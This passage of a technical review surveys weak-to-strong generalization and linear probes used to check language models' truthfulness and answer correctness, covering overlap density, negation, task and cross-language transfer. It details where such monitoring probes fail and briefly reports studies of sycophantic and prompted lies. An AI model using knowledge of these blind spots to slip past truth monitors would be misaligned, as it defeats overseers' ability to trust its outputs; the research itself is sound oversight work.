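The proof treats each function from inputs to predictions as a point, with mean squared difference as the squared distance. The functions that the student could learn form a set, and training picks the member closest to the weak model. If the set contains the true function and is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members, then the lines from the student to the weak model and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the weak model to the truth is then at least the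 sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

Linear functions of frozen activations form a convex set, so the result covers linear probes fitted by least squares. It doesn't cover classification, so it leaves out most probes for truth.

An overseer could measure misfit on hard cases because doing so requires no gold labels. But misfit equals the student's gain in accuracy only if the student has the better representation. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles in a simulation, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. They got the same reversal when they gave both models very little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned the worse representation. If a probe disagrees with many human labels, an overseer can't tell from the amount of disagreement which of the two is wrong.

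### Which assumptions hard cases may break

The worked example depends on four assumptions, and each may fail on the cases that matter to overseers:

- The strong model represents the label perfectly. If a question is beyond its knowledge, it has no such feature, and the first premise of the argument for reuse fails.
- The supervisor's noise is unrelated to the label and absent from the strong model's useful features. Human mistakes follow patterns, and a strong model may represent those patterns well.
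- The label is a number and the loss is squared error. Overseers usually want a yes or no.
- Training cases and test cases come from the same distribution. An overseer who can't produce even weak labels for the hardest cases has to go beyond it.

The second is easy to test in the example. If the strong model also receives ζ as a feature, it can reproduce the weak labels exactly. The misfit then falls to 0, and the strong model's error rises from 0.09 to 0.30, the same as its supervisor's.

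Burns and colleagues produced this failure in language models by adding to every prompt a sentence that stated the weak model's answer and asked for the student's opinion, so copying the supervisor took no skill. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. They also compared sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. A linear student did much better than its labels when the errors were random, but gained very little when the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, which let the student imitate it.

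In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. That may not hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing and are good at predicting what people will say, so a strong model probably has a feature for "what a person would answer". Burns and colleagues give this as one reason to think their results are too optimistic. Another is that the models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining, but they wouldn't have seen questions that require knowledge beyond the human level.

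### Features from pretraining

If weak labels only draw out what a model already represents, they should do little for a model that has barely begun pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 checkpoints from across Pythia-6.9B's pretraining and 317 from across OLMo-7B's. They trained a linear layer on each checkpoint's frozen activations to predict which replies are more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a supervisor model with about a billion parameters. Early checkpoints, such as Pythia's first 15, failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones beat it, and then performance levelled off.

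The students' accuracy also rose with the accuracy of ordinary linear probes on the same copies. For Pythia on one harmlessness dataset, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy (R² ≈ 0.90). It also predicted the students' success better than the model's pretraining loss did. Some of the relationship follows from the design, because both accuracies come from linear functions of the same activations. The accompanying theory drastically simplifies pretraining by representing it as finding the direction of greatest variation in the data. The experiments don't include reasoning or code.

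*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) mathematically analyzes training that changes the strong model's features instead of keeping them fixed. In this analysis, the true score of a reply is a sum of parts, one per task, and each part depends on a single direction in the input. For each task, pretraining has given the strong model a small subspace that contains the direction, and training on a weak model's scores then finds the direction within it. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, however many dimensions the full input has. For s = 100, that is 1,000 examples. Under further conditions, the strong model also keeps its features for other tasks, whereas ordinary supervised finetuning can overwrite those that resemble the target.

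This gives "elicitation" a precise meaning, in which weak labels pick out one direction within a space the model already has. But the theorem covers only two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. It also requires that nearly all training inputs lie in the right subspace and that the weak model's own features already point almost exactly along the true direction. The alignment it guarantees for the student is no better than the weak model's. The result therefore explains how a student could find the right feature efficiently, but it doesn't show that the student's feature ends up more accurate than its supervisor's.

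### Overlap density

A suitable representation isn't enough, because the training cases must also connect the weak labels to it. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, suppose that a case can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. The gain then comes about in four steps:

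1. The weak model labels cases with the easy pattern mostly correctly, and is unreliable on cases with only the hard pattern.
2. Some cases contain both patterns. The weak model gets them right by using the easy one.
3. On those cases the strong model sees the hard pattern together with a correct label, so it can learn what the hard pattern means.
4. It can then classify cases that have only the hard pattern.

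The overlap density is the share of cases that contain both patterns.

Eight cases are enough to show the effect. Each case is a pair (e, h), where e is the easy pattern and h is the hard one. A value of 1 indicates "true", −1 indicates "false", and 0 means the pattern is absent. The weak model reads e, and guesses when e is 0. We assume it guesses right half the time.

| Kind of case | (e, h) | Gold label | Weak label |
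|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | (1, 0) | True | True |
| Easy only | (−1, 0) | False | False |
| Overlap | (1, 1) | True | True |
| Overlap | (−1, −1) | False | False |
| Hard only | (0, 1) | True | True |
| Hard only | (0, 1) | True | False |
| Hard only | (0, −1) | False | False |
| Hard only | (0, −1) | False | True |

Suppose the student is a difference-in-means probe fitted to the weak labels. The four cases labelled "true" by the weak model have mean (0.5, 0.25), and the four labelled "false" have mean (−0.5, −0.25). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the direction w = (1, 0.5), with the boundary at zero. A case at (0, 1) scores 0.5 and one at (0, −1) scores −0.5, so the student gets all four hard-only cases right, although the weak model got only two right. The weak model's guesses on the hard-only cases cancelled out in the means, so all the weight on h came from the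 two overlap cases.

If we replace the overlap cases with two more easy ones, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the means become (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), and w = (1, 0). Every hard-only case then scores exactly 0, so the student can only guess, and the gain disappears. Its activations still contain h, but the labels contain no information about how to use it. If the weak model had also happened to mislabel the first hard-only case, the weight on h would be negative, and the student would get all four hard-only cases wrong and do worse than its supervisor.

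Shin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by fitting linear probes to Llama 3 8B with labels from a much smaller model, Qwen1.5 0.5B. They varied the share of overlap cases from 0% to 100%, and accuracy generally rose with overlap. On some datasets, the probes were less accurate than the smaller model when there were too few overlap cases or the method for finding them was too noisy. On others, they approached the accuracy reached by training on correct labels.

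The method for finding overlap cases needs no gold labels. It classifies a case as hard-only if the weak model has low confidence on it. Among the rest, it counts a case as overlap if its activation has a large inner product with that of some hard-only case. This is a rough method, and real cases may not divide neatly into two patterns. A dataset with few overlap cases also yields only a small training set when the required share of overlap cases is high, which complicates the experiment.

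### Choosing source cases

The overlap in the source cases matters more than their number. Ten thousand questions about capital cities may all be easy-only and so contribute nothing to a probe for flaws in long programs. Shin and colleagues turned this into a selection rule that samples from several data sources, estimates the overlap in each, and increasingly draws on the most promising one. When one source had 90% overlap and another had 10%, the rule beat random sampling on some datasets but not all.

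Overlap makes the hard pattern learnable, but a probe may still not learn it. In the eight-case example, unregularized logistic regression keeps increasing the weight on e, which predicts the labels perfectly wherever it is present, while the weight on h shrinks towards zero. The best source cases are therefore ones where the overseer can easily get the answer from information that the model's activations don't contain. For instance, an overseer could plant a flaw in a long program and keep a record of it. The record makes the label certain, but the model is given only the code. A probe fitted to such programs can't rely on the record, although it may still learn some quirk of planted flaws that natural ones lack.

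## Whether truth is encoded the same way in simple and hard statements

The second premise of the argument for reuse is that the model represents truth the same way in easy and hard cases. If it doesn't, good source cases won't help. Researchers usually test this premise by fitting a probe on one kind of case and scoring it on another.

Published AUROCs from such tests range from about 0 to about 1. Much of that spread comes from what each probe had to detect, which layer it read, and how varied its source cases were.

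### Statements the model reads and answers it gives

A model may represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false when it reads the sentence, yet still answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital. Researchers use the term "truth direction" for both input truth, which is whether a statement the model reads is true, and output correctness, which is whether the model's own answer is right.

Probing for input truth and probing for output correctness differ when the model is mistaken. If the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its activations will probably represent that statement as true, and a probe for input truth will classify it as true. A probe for output correctness is trained on data that labels the same answer wrong, so it has to rely on something else, such as signs that the model is unsure or that the question is hard. Those signs could differ from task to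 task even if the representation of truth does not. Poor transfer between probes for output correctness is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents input truth.

### How negation reverses a probe

"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true, and any model that can locate Paris can work out both. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction on affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A score that far below 0.5 means the direction usually ranked false negated statements above true ones.

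Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this reversal in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) with two directions:

activation = mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and the mean is taken over all statements of the same kind. The general direction t_G points towards "true" in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity direction t_P points towards "true" in affirmative statements and towards "false" in negated ones.

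If t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and we leave out the means, the difference in means on the two affirmative statements below points along (1, 2).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

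The affirmative probe gets both negated statements wrong. If t_G were longer than t_P, say t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), the same method would give the direction (2, 1), which scores the true negated statement at 3 and the false one at −3. So if the two directions are at right angles, the probe inverts negated statements exactly when the polarity direction, t_P, is longer.

Correcting for polarity takes little computation. The difference in means is proportional to t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and to t_G − t_P for negated ones, so adding the two cancels the polarity direction, t_P. Vicidomini's general direction, built this way, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a general direction once, on Qwen3-32B, and scores it on 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of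 the negative cases, it caught a median of only 50% of the positive cases.

Negation breaks the third premise. The second still holds, because truth is encoded along t_G in both affirmative and negated statements. But p is always 1 in affirmative source cases, so t_P fits their labels as well as t_G does.

### Harder statements built from the same facts

A probe may fail on hard statements because the model doesn't know the answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reduces this problem by making statements harder without using more obscure facts. Its six factual tasks, F0 to F5, are all about which country a city is in, and differ in how many facts they require and how those facts combine. Its three arithmetic tasks, A1 to A3, use one, two or three operations, and each false equation is off by at most 10.

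| Task | What it requires | Example | Variance along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Rome is in Italy | 17.0% |
| F1 | One fact, negated | Rome is not in Peru | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two facts | Rome is in Italy and Lima is in Peru | 29.3% |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Milan | 3.3% |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo | 1.1% |
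| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy and 1 in Peru: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo, Quito | 1.1% |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Their main model was the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For every task and layer, they fitted a logistic probe to the last token's activation on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest. The last column gives the share of total variation in the layer 25 activations that lies along the probe's direction. That share is a sixth in F0 and one two-hundredth in A3, so a probe for the harder tasks has to detect a much weaker signal.

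On F0 to F3, probes detected truth almost perfectly by the early to middle layers. On F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks, truth became readable only in much later layers. A model can solve F3, which looks like a counting task, by checking two cities separately, as in F2. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, the probe's AUROC on its own task fell from about 1.0 to not far above 0.8. With five cities it was only slightly lower, at 0.8. Counting itself seems to make these statements hard, more than the length of the list does.

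How well a probe works on negated statements also depends on the layer. F0 probes were nearly perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards, but on the negated statements in F1 their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers they transferred well. At layer 7 the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so their two directions may describe a stage of the computation rather than its result. An overseer who chose a layer by accuracy on F0 could easily have picked layer 4, because the failure on F1 doesn't show up in the F0 scores.

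At layer 25, probes fitted on F0 worked well on F1 and F2, but their AUROC fell sharply on F4 and F5. The paper is inconsistent about F3. The main text describes it as an exception to the failure on counting tasks, while the appendix groups it with F4 and F5 as tasks where transfer stays low.

Fitting probes on harder cases did not solve the problem. A probe fitted on F3 reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on F4. A probe fitted on A1 did much worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and one fitted on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3. Transfer evidently did not depend on shared subject matter. The probe fitted on single sums averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2, which are non-arithmetic statements about cities, while a probe fitted on counts over two cities could not classify counts over five.

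The result for F4 is the clearest evidence against the second premise. The model's activations contain much information about whether those statements are true, but a probe fitted on easier statements about the same cities misses most of it. A3 is weaker evidence. With one of the instructions described below, even a probe fitted on A3 statements reached only 0.59, so the model may not have worked out the answer by the last token.

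Poulis and colleagues did not let the models write out their reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found that probes on hard questions can improve a great deal as a model reasons. The harder statements are also longer, so a probe could be reacting to length. Poulis and colleagues found the same broad pattern in all four models they tested, which have between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

**Asking the model to judge.** In the results so far, the model only read each statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the statement after a question asking whether it is correct and ended the prompt with "Answer:". For F0 to F2, probes fitted on these prompts were almost at right angles to those fitted on plain statements, but they pointed in similar directions to each other even when the instructions were worded differently. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer:", the directions stayed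 close to those for plain statements.

On the new prompts, the old arithmetic probes lost some accuracy, those for F0 and F1 dropped sharply at certain layers, and those for F3 to F5 lost a lot of accuracy at all layers. Some probes transferred better than before once they were refitted under the instructions. The average AUROC of the A1 probe on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the A2 probe, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. A prefix of random words changed the probe directions somewhat but brought no similar improvement. Transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed low under every instruction. An overseer should therefore fit a probe under the prompt it will be used with, but can't expect the prompt to make a probe fitted on easy cases work on hard ones.

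### A shared direction in more capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that weak models lack a consistent truth direction and strong ones have it. They fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
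|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The threshold for success is low, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.51 counts. Each model was also probed at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, the layer at which Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity directions about equal in the instruction-tuned version. The model might have passed on more topics if it had been probed a few layers later.

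*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the transfer results that Marks and Tegmark published for their probes with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of a statement. After training on claims that one number is larger than another, the wording classifier got every claim that one number is *smaller* than another wrong, presumably because the same pairs of numbers now had the opposite labels. The probe did little better on Llama-2-13B, with 7% accuracy, and was close to chance on Llama-2-70B, with 55%. When the training data included both affirmative and negated statements about cities, the probes were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations, compared with 50% for the wording classifier.

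Bao and colleagues' most useful result for overseers is that a probe fitted on the truth of simple statements can help identify which of a model's own answers are correct. They applied such a probe to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct. The probe classified 80% of them as correct, and 64% of those were, so only about 20% of the answers it rejected were correct. Probes fitted on the simple statements also ranked answers to MMLU questions better than probes fitted on MMLU itself. However, the MMLU probes had only about 4,000 training examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they may have been a weak baseline.

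### Directions that differ by task

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view. It studies the correctness of model answers on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, with another language model judging whether each answer was right. Probes fitted on any one of three factual question sets also worked on the other two, but this transfer did not extend to the biology and mathematics sets.

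Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Azizian and colleagues then fitted sparse probes, which use as few coordinates of the activation as possible. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates.

Training on more varied data did not help much. Probes fitted on six of the question sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh. So did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes, even though the weights were chosen using labels from the seventh set. A classifier that could route each case to one of 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same data.

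The failure affected thresholds too. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a question set that the probe had not seen. An ordinary threshold accepted 34% on average, and 69% in bad cases (the 80th percentile). The most cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

A truth direction can fail even on a task that seems close to the original one. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a truth direction for medical questions mostly still worked when the wording changed between formal and informal language, but failed to transfer between two collections of exam questions.

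I don't think the cosines by themselves show that the tasks share nothing, though.

In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 is far more overlap than chance would give. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also attributes failed transfer to nearly perpendicular task directions, and the same caution applies. These probes also detect output correctness, so they may differ because uncertainty looks different in biology and in arithmetic.

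### A spectrum from general to specific

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both views are partly right. In this account, a model has some truth directions that work in almost every domain, some that work in a few and some that work in only one. A probe fitted on one domain picks up a mixture of them.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe fitted on any one type worked well on the others. For example, a probe fitted on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. They then added two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against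 what the user expects and counts as the lie. Probes fitted on other data scored only about 0.55 on either kind.

In the other direction, a probe fitted on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth. This is worse than guessing but still informative, since reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72. True statements are labeled as lies in the expectation-inverted dataset, so a probe fitted on it that partly tracks literal truth will score ordinary statements in reverse.

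A single linear probe fitted on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Poor transfer between two domains therefore doesn't prove that they have no direction in common. In the negation example, the affirmative probe got every negated statement wrong, although the direction (1, 0) classified all four statements correctly. Nothing in the source cases favored that direction during fitting.

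A probe trained jointly on several domains can also succeed without finding a shared representation of truth. Suppose true and false statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one domain, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. The direction (1, 1) classifies all four correctly, but it only adds two unrelated features. Azizian and colleagues found something similar in practice, as a probe trained on all seven question sets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. A stricter test leaves a whole domain out of training, as Azizian and colleagues did. This is also closer to the overseer's position, because joint training needs labels from the hard domain.

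To find both general and domain-specific truth directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from every activation, and repeated. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate across domains. After removing several general directions, they could still fit accurate probes within a single domain, but these were close to chance in other domains. A probe trained on easy cases may therefore be highly accurate on those cases while relying on a direction that tracks truth only there.

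They also found a better way to compare probes than the ordinary cosine:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and which vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test cases. Suppose w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5), and the coordinates vary independently, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 0.01. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted version is 0.995, because the second coordinate varies too little to affect the scores much.

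Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But an overseer can't use the weighted similarity to predict transfer to unlabelled cases, because w_B comes from a probe fitted on labels from the target domain.

Further training can make the directions that encode truth in different kinds of statements less alike. Probes fitted on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in a 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 in the chat model trained from it.

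### Transfer between questions the model answers itself

Two papers from November 2026 test output correctness on questions that need only recall. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove cues such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each model answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word alone could predict whether the word was right.

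In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a new type of small non-linear probe, trained on TriviaQA with balanced labels, had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, another set of factual questions, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. For Gemma-2-2b, a conventional probe did slightly better than the new one on TriviaQA (0.77 against 0.76) but much worse on HaluEval (0.65 against 0.74). The new probes did better in five of the six transfer comparisons across the models. The two methods also read different token positions, so the balanced labels may not explain the whole difference.

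*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe outperforms a baseline that always guesses the more common label. For a Llama model, probes kept 81% of that advantage on a new set of questions. For a Qwen model and a Gemma model, the figures were −14% and −54%, so on average the transferred probes did worse than the baseline. The Gemma figure reflects two sharp drops when the probes were tested on PopQA.

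Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) make the broadest comparison for reasoning tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from the model's written reasoning and patched each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation a success if the patched run gave the correct answer. These labels differ slightly from whether the model's own answer was right, because a chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still contain successes.

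They fitted a linear probe for this label on each of 25 tasks and tested it on the other 24, which gives 600 pairs of tasks per model:

| Average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, new questions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Different task, same type of reasoning | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Different type of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 |

For each model, 587 of the 600 pairs scored above 0.5. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe might have done well just by detecting position. Control probes that could use only position scored 0.52 and 0.51 on new tasks, so position explains little of the result.

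Very different kinds of reasoning therefore share some of the signal, but averaged over all pairs of different tasks, the probes kept a little under half of their advantage over guessing. Arithmetic was the most isolated type for Llama, whose arithmetic probes averaged an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of reasoning. A probe fitted on simple arithmetic, where labels are easiest to get, would be a poor choice for overseeing those other types.

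## Probes trained in one language and used in another

Translating "Rome is in Italy" into Arabic changes its words, tokens and script but not its truth value, so the label on the English statement also applies to the Arabic one. A change of task usually alters much more, because the subject, the difficulty and the kind of reasoning all change at once. Translation is therefore a convenient way to test whether a model encodes the same knowledge in the same way when its input looks different.

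### What translation keeps and what it changes

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 claims in eight languages, half of them true. Claims like these keep their true or false labels when translated, but a model's own answer to a question can be right in one language and wrong in another. In an example from *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named the capital of Irion County in English and German but got it wrong in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Researchers who probe for output correctness therefore have to label the model's answers separately in each language.

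Translation and marking errors can both make a good probe look worse. Some translation models turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future". Datta and colleagues chose a better translator, and they judged 80% to 96% of its translations correct in samples of 50 items per category and language. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, which penalised alternative spellings. This rule agreed with human judgement on 90% to 100% of the sampled answers in English and 78% to 96% of those in other languages.

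Some content can't be translated. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) dropped 45 of 817 questions because they were unclear or lost their meaning in Arabic. Even a faithful translation may need a different label, because whether a joke is offensive or a request is harmful can depend on where someone says it.

Success across languages is also weak evidence that a probe will work on harder content. A probe could work in eight languages and still miss a flaw in a long program, because translating a statement doesn't add steps to checking it. Checking "Rome is in Italy" requires one fact in any language. Poulis and colleagues found that probes failed when statements about cities required counting.

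### Conflicting results on wrong answers

Hallucination detectors try to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Datta and colleagues trained small neural networks with one hidden layer to do this from the model's final layer, at the first token of its answer. They used four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs on questions about capitals, for detectors that read the output of the attention part:

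| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The activations contained useful information in every language, but the English-trained detectors missed most of it. Pooled training nearly closed the gap but required labels in the test language.

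The loss was much smaller on multiple-choice science questions. English-trained detectors averaged about 0.62 in Bengali, compared with 0.64 for detectors trained on Bengali. This may be because these answers began with a letter from A to D in every language, so the detectors read the activation at a familiar token. Answers about capitals began with a word in the local language, often in another script.

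Alansari and colleagues found that transfer from English to Arabic depended heavily on the model. They asked six models the same 772 questions in both languages, with GPT-4o judging the answers:

| Model | Trained and tested on Arabic | Trained on English, tested on Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.760 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.706 | 0.667 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.794 | 0.634 |
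| ALLaM-7B | 0.647 | 0.507 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.789 | 0.433 |

The detector transferred between languages with no loss of performance on Phi-4-mini, but did worse than guessing on SILMA, an Arabic-optimised model. SILMA's activations contained the relevant information, since a detector trained on Arabic scored 0.789. The detectors used token probabilities and summaries of how activations and attention change between layers, rather than the activations themselves.

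*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports the most favourable results on output correctness. It tests linear probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The models answered questions about a passage, and the probes predicted whether each answer matched the reference. Across two token positions in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes trained on Hindi or English had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.991 on Hinglish. The Hindi-trained probe did better than the English-trained one in all six comparisons.

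This was an easier test than moving between two separate languages. Singh made the Hinglish by replacing some of the content words in 2,242 Hindi items with English ones, aiming for 40%, while keeping the Hindi grammar. The Hindi-trained probes had therefore seen the original version of every test item. The English training set had only 1,190 items, so it could have matched at most about half of the test items.

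The labels are also a problem. Mistral-7B answered fewer than 1% of the Hindi and Hinglish questions correctly (17 of 2,242 in Hindi), so a few cases can change the AUROC a lot. Singh marked answers by their word overlap with the reference, so a correct answer in English would be marked wrong against a Hindi reference. If the models often answered in English, a probe could have scored well by detecting the language of the answer.

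In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) translated ready-made answers and kept their labels, which avoided having to label the answers again. With Mistral-7B, their detector, which combines features from many layers, had an AUROC of 0.98 on English, 0.96 on French, 0.89 on Bangla (Bengali) and 0.78 on Amharic. The paper doesn't make clear whether the detector was trained only on English, so these results are stronger evidence that detection gets harder in languages with less training data than they are that an English detector transfers.

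*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones, even when the prompts had matching lengths. But the probe could be detecting some other difference between prompts that elicit lies and honest ones, if that difference also persists across languages.

### Grammar probes across 17 languages

Probes for grammaticality can be tested in many more languages, because researchers have built large sets of sentence pairs that differ only in one error. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) finds that English-trained probes work to some extent on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. Probes trained on other languages transfer less well, and the paper suggests this is because English dominates the pretraining data.

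*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) has the largest comparison, covering 17 languages in one model, XGLM-1.7B. For each language, Rahbar trained a logistic probe on the middle layer at the verb to tell correct subject-verb agreement from incorrect, then tested it on the other 16 languages. Across the 272 ordered pairs, accuracy fell as the difference between the two languages' grammars (their typological distance) grew (r = −0.66).

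This looks like evidence that models encode grammar differently in distant languages. But some of the probes didn't work in their own language:

| Language | Accuracy of its own probe (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.375 |
| Urdu | 0.433 |
| Turkish | 0.493 |
| Arabic | 0.497 |

A failed transfer is not evidence about whether two languages encode agreement the same way if the probe also fails in the language it was trained on. Suppose a probe trained on Turkish is right half the time on both Turkish and Basque. Because it never found the Turkish encoding, we would expect this result whether the two encodings were identical or had nothing in common.

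If a probe trained on Arabic, the target language, can't detect Arabic agreement errors, the model may not represent them at that layer and position, so a probe trained on Basque may have nothing to find there. In that case, the first premise would fail and the second would remain untested.

Without the four languages, 156 pairs remain and the correlation weakens to −0.47. When Rahbar resampled whole languages to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval ran from −0.77 to +0.18. The broken probes don't fully explain the change, because those four languages are also among the five most distant from the rest, and removing the extremes of a range usually weakens a correlation. The data can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of unreliable probes.

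Training set size doesn't explain why the four probes failed. Sixteen of the languages had 180 training examples each, and Basque, with only 163, reached an accuracy of 0.755. To avoid mistaking noise for a working probe, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* compares each probe with others fitted to shuffled labels and counts it as successful only if it beats them by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. By that test, grammaticality generalises across languages "to some degree".

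Rahbar also steered the model with the probe directions and measured how much this changed the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. A language's own direction raised this difference by 6.21 more than a random direction of the same size, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 500. Directions from other languages raised it by 2.85 more than random ones, a factor of about 17. Each of the 17 languages' directions beat random ones on average when used on the other languages. This includes the four languages whose probes performed no better than guessing, so a direction may steer the model even if it can't classify sentences.

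Real directions had a larger effect than random ones, and the difference seemed to shrink as the distance between the two languages grew. Treating the 272 language pairs as independent gives p = 0.0006 for this trend. But each language appears in 32 pairs, so one unusual language can affect many results. Shuffling the language labels instead of the pairs gives p = 0.155, which is not evidence of a trend.

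### How much of an English direction remains

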